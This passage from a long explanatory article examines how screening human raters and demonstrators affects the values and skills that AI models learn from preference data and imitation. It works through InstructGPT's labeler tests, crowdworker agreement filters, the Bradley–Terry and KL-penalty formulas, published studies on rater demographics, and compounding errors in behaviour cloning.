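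A cutoff of 75 percent is also hard to meet on tasks like these. In an earlier project on rating summaries, which Ouyang and colleagues cite for comparison, researchers agreed with each other only 73 percent of the time. Someone who agreed at that rate would pass the 20-pair test only slightly more than half the time.

The fourth criterion was a substitute for choosing people by background. OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively recognize sensitive content in many areas, but Ouyang and colleagues write that for legal reasons they could not hire contractors on demographic criteria. They could select people partly for their opinions, but could not directly correct any resulting change in the mix of nationalities or ages.

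OpenAI later sent its labelers a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. About three quarters were under 35, and none was 65 or older. Seventeen had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 percent of those who gave a nationality, and Americans 17 percent. By these figures, the labelers were unlike the general public of any one country. OpenAI published no matching figures for the people it turned away, so it is not possible to tell from the survey how much the test contributed to this difference.

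OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons. There were no other raters to outvote an unusual judgment, so the choice of which contractors to admit mattered more than it would have with five raters per comparison.

### Labelers who skipped the test

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group of held-out labelers from the same suppliers. This group took no screening test and produced no training data. The held-out labelers agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for the screened labelers. Both figures have a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so their ranges do not overlap. The held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the screened labelers did.

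This is some evidence that the test did not create an unusually like-minded group. It also weakens the case that OpenAI needed the test to keep out spam, since people choosing at random between two answers would agree only half the time.

But the comparison could easily have missed a real effect on values. Both groups came through the same two suppliers, so they had already passed much of the same screening. The held-out labelers had not taken the test, and if most of them would have passed, the two groups should look alike whatever effect the test has. The 77.3 percent also measures agreement within the group, and agreement can be high within each of two groups that want opposite things.

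The choice between InstructGPT and GPT-3 was also fairly easy. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-size GPT-3 model 85 percent of the time. People with very different values can agree that an answer that follows the instructions is better than one that ignores them. If the held-out labelers mostly judged such clear contrasts, while the screened labelers also compared answers that were similar to each other for the training data, that alone could explain why the held-out labelers agreed more often.

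In a second experiment, Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model depended on particular people. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on four and had it predict the choices of the fifth, repeating this for each group. The models correctly predicted 69.6 percent of the choices of people they had not learned from and 72.4 percent of the choices of people they had. This small drop shows that the models had learned more than the quirks of a few individuals. However, the five groups appear to have consisted of screened labelers, so the result is only weak evidence about people the screening test would have rejected. A better experiment would compare those who passed with those who failed, using answers that divide opinion.

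### The case for screening

The held-out labelers worked carefully enough without a test, but other groups of workers do not. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) ran the same task on Mechanical Turk with four sets of entry requirements. Workers rated how real 100 photographs and 100 images generated by Stable Diffusion looked on a scale from 1 to 5, with three workers rating each image. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

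| Workers admitted | Agreement | Median seconds per task | Generated images | Real photos | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 5,000 past tasks, at least 99% approved | 0.11 | 12 | 3.81 | 4.78 | 0.97 |
| The same, in an English-speaking country | 0.39 | 16 | 2.83 | 4.43 | 1.60 |
| The same, plus a three-question skill test | 0.37 | 20 | 2.71 | 4.32 | 1.61 |
| Amazon's Masters | 0.53 | 25 | 2.65 | 4.58 | 1.93 |

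The gap between the last two scores matters most because the researchers knew which images were real. The Masters separated real photographs from generated images twice as well as the least restricted group, so they were more accurate as well as more uniform. An almost perfect approval record was a poor guarantee of careful work. However, the skill test reduced the supply of workers and made collecting the ratings slower.

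Careless rating can bias scores as well as add random error. The least restricted group scored the generated images more than a point higher than the Masters did, so a developer who relied on that group's scores would have thought the image generator was much better than it was. Careless choices can also make a strong preference look weaker. If 80 percent of attentive raters prefer the friendly note about the barking dog, but 30 percent of all raters click at random, only 71 percent of the choices will favor it.

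Even knowledgeable people make errors, and respect for diverse opinion does not excuse them. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which medical experts were more likely than laypeople to mark a text as stating a medical relationship when it did not. The experts already knew that the relationship was real. A rater who overlooks a dangerous dose in a chatbot's answer has also made an error, and a developer has good reason to keep that judgment out of the training data.

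Low agreement can also come from the task. When Otani and colleagues replaced vague labels with more specific ones, agreement about realism rose from 0.18 to 0.39 under the same entry requirements. Later, Masters reached 0.41 on images made from ordinary captions but only 0.13 on images made from deliberately difficult prompts. A company using a cutoff between those two values would have accepted the same kind of worker for the first set and rejected them for the second.

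### Removing people who disagree

Companies and researchers can also screen raters for agreement after the work has started. *DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset of 121,634 sentences for training models to recognize positive and negative opinions. Five Mechanical Turk workers labeled each sentence as positive, negative, mixed or without sentiment. In the first round, which drew on online reviews, the researchers uploaded several thousand sentences at a time, then checked how often each worker agreed with the majority. They removed anyone who disagreed more than 80 percent of the time and had other workers relabel the sentences that person had labeled.

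This limit is very lenient. Someone who clicked at random among the four labels would disagree with the majority about 75 percent of the time. If they labeled 45 sentences, the median per worker in the finished first round, they would have only about a 17 percent chance of crossing the limit. Thoughtful dissenters would rarely disagree more often than a random clicker, so the rule probably removed few of them.

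Repeated labeling had given many sentences more than five labels, so Potts and colleagues next kept the labels from the workers who agreed most with the majority. This step can discard reasonable answers. For the sentence "Good food nasty attitude by hostesses", three workers chose mixed and two chose negative, and either answer makes sense. A worker who often chose the less popular label for such sentences would rank lower than one who chose the majority label.

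Potts and colleagues judged that the labels improved substantially, because many of the discarded ones had looked random. They said they did not know why particular workers disagreed, and listed inattention, poor reading comprehension and "a genuinely different perspective" as possible causes. They paid everyone for their work, removed people without damaging their records on the site, and published all five final labels for each sentence. Later users can therefore see the remaining disagreement, but not the labels of the people removed.

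Some dataset makers may exclude a point of view on purpose. Díaz and colleagues list questions for documenting how a dataset's labelers were chosen, among them whether certain perspectives would be harmful to include and how the makers screened them out. In their hypothetical example, a team wants labels for toxic tweets but does not want the views of people who take part in hateful online communities. The team picks several tweets it considers unambiguously toxic and rejects anyone who does not label them that way. The team is filtering people by their values, but it does so openly and can defend the choice. A company that removes people for low agreement may apply a similar filter without noticing.

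The hypothetical test looks much like an ordinary attention test, in which a company mixes in a few questions that anyone who reads them will answer correctly. An instruction to select the second note checks only whether a person is reading, while a question about whether a tweet is toxic also checks whether the person shares the team's idea of toxicity. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* recommends control questions so clear-cut that no reasonable person could disagree, but someone still has to judge which questions meet that standard. The same paper describes Venezuelan workers whose image labels looked like errors because some Spanish words cover slightly different objects from their English translations.

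The threat of removal can also change how people answer. According to a survey that Díaz and colleagues cite, 94 percent of crowdworkers have had work rejected or gone unpaid. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labeling, describes workers who suppress their own views and guess what the customer wants because they fear losing pay. A rater who prefers formal notes may thus learn to pick friendly ones to keep the job. The pool's judgments would then be less diverse, even though the pool itself would look as diverse as before.

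### Statistical models of reliability

Instead of removing people, a developer can count some raters' answers more than others'. Dawid and Skene published an influential method for this in 1979, and Potts and colleagues note that much later work has followed similar strategies. The method estimates the correct answers and the raters' error rates together:

1. Start with a guess at the correct answer to each question, usually the majority's choice.
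2. For each rater, estimate how often they give each answer when a particular answer is correct.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer being correct, giving more weight to reliable raters.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

In the simplest case, there are two equally likely answers, and a rater is right with probability a whichever answer is correct. Each vote then multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by a/(1 − a). A vote from someone with an estimated accuracy of 90 percent multiplies the odds by 9. A vote from someone at 60 percent multiplies them by 1.5, so five such votes for the same answer multiply them by about 7.6, which is not enough to outvote the one rater at 90 percent.

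This method makes sense for checking whether a note mentions the hours of the barking, but it goes wrong when raters judge which note is better and differ in taste. Suppose a rater prefers formal notes and picks the majority's favorite only 20 percent of the time. The method keeps this rater but estimates their accuracy at 20 percent, so each vote they cast counts as evidence against the chosen note, multiplying its odds by 0.2/0.8, or one quarter.

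The method can also produce near certainty when raters are divided. If 100 raters split 60 to 40 and each has an estimated accuracy of 60 percent, the 20 extra votes put the odds that the majority's choice is correct at more than 3,000 to 1. Those odds don't measure the share of people who prefer that choice. A model trained on them would assign near certainty to an answer that 40 percent of raters rejected.

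Munir and colleagues call the underlying mistake the "noisy sensor" fallacy, because it treats people as faulty instruments that all measure the same thing. The criticism is fair for matters of taste and values, but the method remains useful for the many rating tasks that have correct answers. Munir and colleagues also mention newer versions of the method that estimate a spread of answers to each question instead of a single correct one.

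### Telling carelessness from dissent

A company can learn more about a rater by repeating questions, for example by showing the same pair of notes a week later with their positions swapped. A rater who clicks at random will choose the same note about half the time, while one who cares about formality will usually choose the formal note again. Swapping the positions also exposes raters who always click on the left.

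The 20-pair test gives very different results if the company scores consistency instead of agreement. Suppose it shows all 20 pairs twice and passes people who make the same choice both times on at least 15 of them. Someone who clicks at random has a 0.02 probability of passing. A careful rater who is 90 percent consistent has a 0.99 probability of passing, whichever notes they prefer, including formal ones.

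Consistency does not prove that someone is thinking, though. A person who always picks the longer note, copies a chatbot's choices, or misunderstands the task and keeps choosing the worse note will also be consistent. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* lists other checks that do not depend on matching the majority, such as how long people take and whether their answers to related questions fit together. Otani and colleagues found that their fastest group was also the least accurate, which supports looking at time, but some good raters are quick.

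Written reasons can settle many of the remaining cases. A rater might choose the formal note because its clear deadline and list of dates would help if the neighbor ignored it. A reviewer can accept that argument without sharing the preference. But if the rater writes that the note never mentions the dog when it does, the reviewer has found an error. Munir and colleagues describe methods that use such explanations to distinguish real consensus from low effort. They also cite work on hate speech in conflict zones, where labelers disagreed in as many as 71 percent of cases and discussion among local experts brought out context that the labels missed.

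Reasons take time to write and to read, so a company would probably ask for them only when a consistent rater keeps disagreeing. Asking for reasons also favors fluent writers, and a careless rater can have a chatbot invent them. If the reviewer accepts only arguments that sound like their own, the company is still screening raters for agreement, just at a later step.

### What published work reveals about current practice

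Agreement remains a common standard of quality. Munir and colleagues reviewed papers published between 2020 and 2025 and conclude that dataset makers typically choose annotators for past accuracy, speed and low disagreement with others. They go too far in arguing that high agreement scores require removing dissenting people or labels, since Otani and colleagues doubled agreement just by rewording the questions. But removing people is often easier than rewriting a task, and dataset makers face pressure to report a high score. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 dataset makers for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* and report that reviewers of scientific papers may ask for agreement scores even when a dataset is meant to capture disagreement, and take a low score as a sign of bad data.

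Those interviews also show that it can be hard to check who remains after screening. One participant said that asking annotators about some personal attributes may be illegal in certain countries, and Zhao and colleagues add that data vendors may refuse to share demographic details. A developer may therefore know how often its raters agree without knowing their demographics.

The largest recent count, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 academic papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported the recruitment method for 90.4 percent of the tasks, but mentioned training annotators for only 18.7 percent. They provided guidelines complete enough to repeat the work for 34.1 percent. Papers that used people to evaluate models gave less information about quality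 control than papers that created datasets.

It can be especially hard to tell from a paper whether researchers removed any annotations. To check the AI model's accuracy, Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave pairs of trained academics the full text of a smaller set of papers and had them record, among other things, whether the researchers had filtered annotations after collecting them. The readers gave the same answer for 66 percent of the tasks, and their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.19.

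## How the mix of raters changes a model's values

Screening can shift the opinions in a pool of raters, but the effect on the model depends on how training uses their choices. In theory, a standard method of preference-based training can make a view held by a tiny majority of raters appear in a large majority of the model's outputs. Experiments with real raters have mostly found modest effects, partly because people in the same demographic group often disagree.

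### From choices to rewards

A reward model gives every answer a number, its reward, and training adjusts these numbers until they fit the raters' choices. Developers usually link the two with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For two answers to the same prompt, A and B, the probability that a rater prefers A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for A and B. The probability that a rater prefers A is 50 percent if the rewards are equal, 73 percent if A's is higher by 1, and 88 percent if A's is higher by 2. Conversely, if a share p of raters prefer A, the difference r(A) − r(B) that fits their choices is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds.

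The Bradley–Terry model assigns each answer a single reward that applies to everyone. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) point out in *BA-DPO* that it therefore treats each choice as a noisy but unbiased measurement of quality. When two groups of raters have different tastes, the reward model fits the overall split in their choices, which depends on each group's share of the pool.

In the earlier example, a screen turned an even split of applicants into a pool with 60 percent from the first group and 40 percent from the second. Suppose these raters compare two friendly notes about the barking dog. Note A suggests a chat over coffee, and note B suggests exchanging text messages. Sixty percent of the first group prefer A, compared with 38 percent of the second. Support for A is therefore 49 percent among the applicants, but 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 38, or 51.2 percent, in the selected pool. A's reward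 minus B's moves from −0.040 to +0.048, a very small change that gives A the higher reward.

### From rewards to outputs

The next stage trains the policy to write answers with high rewards. If reward were the only goal, the policy could drift into strange text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, multiplied by a number called β. A small β lets the policy move far from the starting model.

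This problem has an exact solution. For each possible answer y to a prompt, the best policy has:

final probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when comparing two answers, and substituting the Bradley–Terry rewards gives:

final odds of A over B = starting odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

The exponent enlarges small majorities. With β = 0.02, it is 50. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and 49 percent of raters prefer A, the final odds of A over B are (0.49/0.51)^50, or 0.135, so the policy writes A about 12 percent of the time. If the share of raters who prefer A rises by 2.2 points, to 51.2 percent, the odds become 11 to 1 and the policy writes A about 92 percent of the time, an increase of 80 points.

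The value of β matters enormously here. The table gives A's share of the outputs for three pools, again with an even starting model.

| β | 49% of raters prefer A | 51.2% prefer A | 60% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 51% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 62% | 98% |
| 0.02 | 12% | 92% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, the policy reproduces the raters' split. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model wrote A 1 percent of the time, then at β = 0.02 the change in the pool would raise A's final share from about 0.1 percent to 10 percent.

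### How closely real training follows the formula

The example assumes that a prompt has only two possible answers, that the reward model recovers the pool's split exactly, and that training continues until it reaches the best policy. Real prompts have many possible answers, and developers often stop training early. They may also rescale the rewards, which has the same effect as changing β.

Detecting such a small difference also takes a lot of data. With 1,000 independent ratings from each pool, the two pools would come out in the wrong order by chance about one time in six. Detecting the difference 80 percent of the time, at the usual 5 percent significance level, takes about 8,100 ratings from each pool. Nobody collects that many on one pair of notes, but a reward model can combine thousands of pairs that differ in the same way, such as those where one answer suggests meeting in person.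 With fewer ratings, random error can shift the policy as much as the screen does, because the exponent enlarges both.

Ferrara and colleagues tested this amplification with sixty simulated raters whose biases they had set. The raters compared chatbot answers, each signed with a first name that suggested both a sex and a race. When two answers differed only in the name, the raters chose the one with a name typical of Black Americans about two-thirds of the time. The researchers trained a small model on these choices with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that skips the separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the best policy so that an answer's reward depends on how much the policy has raised its probability, and then fits the policy directly to the raters' choices. The model used names typical of Black Americans 52 percent of the time before this training and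 99 percent afterward, about what the formula gives with β at 0.15.

Results with real raters were less regular. In a dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 people, raters chose longer answers about 73 percent of the time and answers with formatting about as often. Training on these judgments made the small model's answers a third longer, but the share with formatting rose only from 58 to 62 percent, which could be chance. The formula therefore doesn't reliably predict which of the raters' tastes a model will exaggerate.

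Existing chatbots do tend to settle on one answer where people are divided. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, wrote 2,262 everyday dilemmas with two possible actions and asked ten people about each. Where people split evenly, a chatbot's repeated answers to the same dilemma still matched more than 91 percent of the time, averaged across 25 models. If a model initially chose each action equally often and β were 0.1, a 56 percent majority of raters would be enough to produce that consistency. However, the researchers did not study how the models were trained, and one-sided demonstrations could have the same result.

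### Models trained on different groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained models on different groups' ratings and varied how they collected and combined those ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings in all. The 1,761 answers came from an older model without safety filters, and every prompt related to gender. About three people rated each answer.

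The researchers estimated by regression that men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages probably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating, so the gaps between average scores would be smaller.

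For each comparison, Ali and colleagues trained one model on each group's ratings, using the same number from each group. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, scored the trained models' answers with GPT-4o-mini, and pooled the results. They then trained more models on everyone's toxicity ratings, varying the rating scale or how they handled disagreement among raters.

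| What they changed | Effect on the trained models |
|---|---|
| Liberal instead of conservative raters | emotional awareness 5.0 points higher |
| White instead of Black raters | emotional awareness 4.7 points higher |
| Female instead of male raters | toxicity 3.4 points lower |
| Keeping every rating instead of the majority's | toxicity 8.4 points lower |
| Five-point scale instead of a two-point one | toxicity 4.4 points lower |

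Ali and colleagues describe the last two effects as improvements of about 53 and 22 percent and conclude that technical choices mattered more than who the raters were. But those percentages are relative to the weaker method's reduction in toxicity, while the rater-group effects are in percentage points. In the same units, the rating scale mattered about as much as the choice of group, and only the handling of disagreement clearly mattered more.

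Some of that effect could come from having more data, since keeping every rating gives about three times as many training labels as keeping one per answer. But when the researchers averaged each answer's ratings, which also leaves one label, toxicity fell by 22.9 points compared with an untrained model. It fell by 15.8 points with majority voting and by 24.2 when they kept every rating. Averaging probably helps because it preserves some dissent. If three people rate an answer 1, 1 and 5, the majority's rating is 1, but the average rounds to 2.

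Training only on the answers on which every rater agreed reduced toxicity by just 3.9 points. Raters disagreed on 85 percent of the answers, which left only about 260 to learn from. A company that discards disputed items to get cleaner data could lose most of the data it paid for.

These results measure how much toxicity fell, but not whose idea of toxicity the model learned. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts in 85 percent of cases, but it applied one standard to every model. Conservative or Black readers might not agree that the models trained on feedback from liberal or White raters were more emotionally aware. The direction of the result may also simply reflect that feedback changes a model less when raters already consider most answers emotionally aware.

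Raters within each group agreed only weakly about toxicity (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44), so knowing that a rater is a woman or a liberal tells us little about how they will rate a particular answer. The effects were also narrow. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ in emotional awareness, and changing the politics or race of the people who rated emotional awareness did not affect toxicity.

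Questions about gender probably divide men from women and liberals from conservatives more than most questions do, so the gaps could be smaller for ordinary requests. The models were also small, and larger models that have already been trained extensively might respond differently to a few thousand ratings.

Ali and colleagues also compared entirely different groups of raters, such as all liberals with all conservatives. A screen that turns an evenly split pool into a 60/40 pool replaces only a tenth of the raters. If the effects are proportional to the share of raters replaced, it would change these scores by half a point or less. This is compatible with the example's jump from 12 to 92 percent, because that jump depends on a near tie and a very small β, while the scores average over many prompts.

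### Identity and toxicity labels

Earlier work on content moderation also found small differences on average, but larger ones on particular subjects. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), three groups of Americans labeled the same 25,500 comments from news websites. One group identified as African American, another as LGBTQ, and a control group as neither. Each group gave each comment five ratings.

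The control group's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 4 percent lower than the LGBTQ group's and not significantly different from the African American group's. Yet for about one comment in eight, the control group's average rating differed from another group's by at least one point on a four-point scale. These differences went in both directions, so they largely canceled out in the overall figures. Of the comments with large differences, 71 percent mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of the comments on which the groups' averages matched exactly. Some of the large differences must be due to chance, because two sets of five raters from the same group would also disagree at times.

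The researchers trained a separate toxicity classifier on each group's labels. The scores below give the chance that a classifier ranked a toxic text above a harmless one on three test sets.

| Who labeled the training data | Synthetic sentences | HateCheck | News comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 0.973 | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| LGBTQ raters | 0.987 | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| African American raters | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.914 |

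The LGBTQ group's classifier performed best on two tests and worst on the third. Part of the reason may be that the people who wrote each test's answer key had their own views about toxicity. A developer who relied on a single test could easily pick the wrong group of raters for a different use.

All three groups had also passed an agreement screen, a test of 50 questions about toxicity on which applicants needed at least 75 percent correct. The recruiting company then chose the highest scorers. Goyal and colleagues left ambiguous questions about the two identities out of the test to avoid imposing an answer. Even so, the screen may have made the groups more alike by removing people with unusual ideas of toxicity from all three, so differences among unscreened raters could be larger.

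### A panel chosen to resemble the public

The PRISM dataset (Kirk et al., 2024) combines people's scores for chatbot answers with details of their backgrounds, so researchers can use it to test the effect of a more representative pool of raters. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), Sana, Wu and Wells used PRISM to vary the pool and trained a model on each version.

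The researchers drew a panel of 145 people from PRISM's 1,394 raters by lottery, as some governments do for citizens' assemblies. Quotas kept the panel close to the US adult population in age, sex, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. They trained one model on only the panel's judgments, a second on everyone's judgments weighted by each person's chance of being drawn, and a third on everyone's judgments without weights. They trained every model using DPO with β = 0.1 for the same number of steps.

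They compared the models using 75 principles for AI behavior that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers by how well they followed it. The panel's model beat the unweighted model in 62 percent of comparisons, while the weighted model beat it in only 52 percent (confidence interval 50.6 to 53.4).

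Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted method has, on average, the same training objective as drawing a panel. If a representative mix of raters caused the improvement, both methods should therefore have gained about as much. The panel's model may owe most of its lead to something else. It trained on a tenth as many comparisons, repeating each one about 20 times instead of twice, but the order of the models stayed the same when the researchers shortened its training to allow for this. The main experiment also used only one panel, and those 145 people might have given unusually good ratings.

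The weighted model's two-point lead is probably a better guide to the effect of the mix, but even this may be too high, because weighting also gave every rater an equal say before adjusting for demographics. In the unweighted data, people who rated more answers counted for more. The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members came from the US part of the study, and the rest matched the quotas on traits such as age and religion but lived elsewhere. A company that matches its raters to a population on such traits could likewise miss what people learn from living in a particular country.

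### Answers that are too similar

Raters can choose only among the answers on the screen, so even a diverse pool can't teach a model much if those answers all express the same values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. If the model offers only secular replies, the data will not record that some raters wanted a reply that drew on their faith.

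To find out how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers to everyday requests. The researchers had written some of the answers to contrast traditional with secular values, or survival values (an emphasis on economic and physical security) with self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. But 21 language models, when answering in English, almost always leaned toward secular and self-expressive values, and their answers covered only 41 percent of people's preferences.

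Raters usually see at most four answers at a time. When a model generated four answers in the ordinary way, at least one reflected traditional values in only 15 percent of cases, and at least one reflected survival values in 30 percent. Four standard training methods therefore did poorly at teaching models either kind of value from PRISM's answers, even though its raters were varied and 21 models had written the answers.

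As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". This raised the coverage of traditional values to 60 percent and of survival values to 53 percent, and made all the training methods more successful. They used this technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. A company that has already hired varied raters may gain more from changing the answers it shows them than from changing the pool again.

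### Evidence that demographics matter little

Responses to Taubenfeld and colleagues' dilemmas are also evidence against large differences between groups. Their 550 raters made more than 23,000 choices about whether a person should, for example, confront a colleague who spreads lies or let the matter go. The researchers calculated how often each group chose the more empathetic, assertive, impulsive or emotionally controlled action. Men and women differed by no more than 2 percentage points on any trait, and nationalities by no more than 4. The largest gap between age groups was 6 points. People under 35 chose the empathetic action 47 percent of the time, and those aged 45 to 54 chose it 41 percent of the time.

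For ordinary advice, a screen that changes the pool's age or sex balance probably has little effect on the average recommendation. But groups with the same average across hundreds of dilemmas can still disagree about individual ones, as Goyal and colleagues found with toxicity. Most of the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and the published breakdown does not cover religion, politics or education. Individual raters also disagreed about many of the dilemmas, even though the groups hardly differed, so a screen that selects for personality or taste could still shift the pool's choices.

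*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) argues that adding raters from a group is not enough to bring a model closer to that group's views. The researchers had four small language models label offensive or hateful texts and looked at cases where a model chose a label that no human rater had chosen. They built a profile of each model from how unusual these labels were and compared it with similar profiles of human raters. The largest of the ten demographic groups they examined, 169 men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa, was usually the least like the models. About 21 to 22 percent of these men were among the quarter of raters closest to a model, compared with 28 to 29 percent of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

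This is weak evidence about the mix of raters, because the models had never trained on these people's labels. Lai and colleagues suspect that the mismatch comes from the text the models learned from earlier. That is plausible and, if true, would limit what changing the raters later could achieve. But the gap is uncertain. In a group of 169, chance typically moves such a share by about 3 points from the expected 25 percent. The percentages also come from model profiles based on three other datasets. When the researchers used the dataset that the raters had labeled, two of the four models least resembled a different group.

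### When the mix matters

Whether a rater pool should represent the public depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three such roles. If raters only extend the designers' own judgment to more cases, the pool doesn't need to be representative. If they provide evidence that the designers lack, such as whether a phrase offends a certain community, the pool needs people with that knowledge. If they have some authority to decide how the system should behave, representation is a matter of fairness, even when it barely changes the outputs.

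With two groups, the shift in the outputs equals the change in one group's share of the pool multiplied by the difference between the groups' opinions. In the coffee example, that is 10 percent of 22 points. The mix therefore matters most for questions on which the groups differ sharply and the pool is nearly tied, which probably include comments about a rater's own community and answers that touch on religion. It matters much less when one answer is plainly better, which may be why InstructGPT's screened and unscreened labelers preferred the same model. Changing the mix also can't correct a preference that every group shares, such as one for long answers.

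Instructions can matter more than the mix of raters because they can bring the groups' preferences closer together. Suppose the guidelines tell raters to favor a note that gives the neighbor a chance to explain in person, and support for the coffee note rises to 90 percent in the first group and 86 percent in the second. The same screen then moves the pool's support from 88 to 88.4 percent, and most raters prefer the coffee note with or without the screen.

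How a developer combines judgments matters more when a minority has firm, distinct preferences. Suppose 60 percent of a pool always prefers one kind of note and 40 percent always prefers another. If the developer has many people rate each pair and keeps only the majority's choice, recruiting enough people to raise the minority to 45 percent changes nothing. If the developer keeps every judgment and trains with β = 0.1, starting from a model that produces both kinds equally often, the same recruitment raises the minority's kind from about 2 to 12 percent of outputs. Raising β to 1 without recruiting anyone would bring it to 40 percent. But at that setting, an answer that 90 percent of raters rejected for a factual error would still appear 10 percent of the time.

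## How the choice of demonstrators changes a model's skills

Unlike raters, demonstrators supply the answers themselves. A model that imitates them learns their skills, habits and mistakes, and it gets examples only from the situations they encountered. Screening demonstrators can change all of these, but selecting the best individuals does not always produce the best model.

### What imitation copies

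The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is *behavior cloning*, which treats imitation as a prediction problem. A demonstration consists of steps, and at each step the demonstrator is in some state s and takes an action a. For a robot, the state might be what its cameras show, and the action might be a movement of its arm. For a chatbot, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next word, so supervised fine-tuning is a form of behavior cloning. Training looks for the policy π with the lowest value of:

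loss = −(average of log π(a | s) over all demonstrated steps)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to the demonstrator's action. The loss does not measure whether that action was good. If demonstrators often misstate the town's noise rules in their notes about barking dogs, the policy lowers its loss by misstating them too.

When several people provide demonstrations, the policy with the lowest loss reproduces the mixture of their behavior:

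π(a | s) = w₁(s) × π₁(a | s) + w₂(s) × π₂(a | s) + …

Each numbered π describes how one person acts, and each weight w is that person's share of the demonstrations in that state. A screen sets some people's weights to zero and raises the others. Suppose 30 percent of lawyers and 80 percent of mediators would suggest a talk in their note to the neighbor. If the pool is half lawyers and half mediators, 55 percent of the notes suggest a talk. If 70 percent of the pool are lawyers and the rest are mediators, 45 percent do. A model that imitates the pool perfectly will suggest a talk at the same rate as the pool.

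Developers often go further by lowering a setting called *temperature*, which makes the model's most likely choices even more likely. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always takes the most likely option. If the model picked the kind of note in a single choice, the evenly split pool would then produce a model that always suggests a talk, and the pool with more lawyers would produce one that never does.

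### How small errors grow

Training measures errors only in the states that demonstrators visited, but once the policy is running, its own actions determine which states come next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy that errs with probability ε per step in the demonstrators' states can make as many as T²ε errors, on average, over a task of T steps.

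In a simple version of the worst case, the policy's first error takes it to an unfamiliar state, and it gets every later step wrong. If its error rate per step in familiar states is ε, the chance that step t is wrong is 1 − (1 − ε)^t. With an error rate of 1 percent, the policy gets an average of 0.5 steps wrong in a 10-step task, 2 in a 20-step task and 37 in a 100-step task. If it could always return to familiar states after at most five wrong steps, the average for 100 steps would be at most 5.

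Errors do not always grow this fast. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that longer tasks need not require more demonstrations if the model can represent the expert's behavior, training uses the logarithmic loss above, and the total reward stays within a fixed range. In the paper's tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that performance depended strongly on task length when the policy lacked information the expert had. Its results suggest that this mismatch may matter more than a shortage of demonstrations. A similar mismatch could arise when a lawyer writing demonstrations relies on knowledge of a client that is not in the prompt.

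Robots are more vulnerable than chatbots to compounding errors because their movements vary continuously. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a simple policy's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that naturally dampens disturbances. For choices among separate options, such as words, the growth is at most polynomial. More complex policies can avoid the exponential growth, and so can demonstrations that are sufficiently spread out over different states. More demonstrations also helped in the simulations in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), where compounding errors had a large effect with 100 demonstrations but a much smaller one with more than 200.

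### Experts who rarely need to recover

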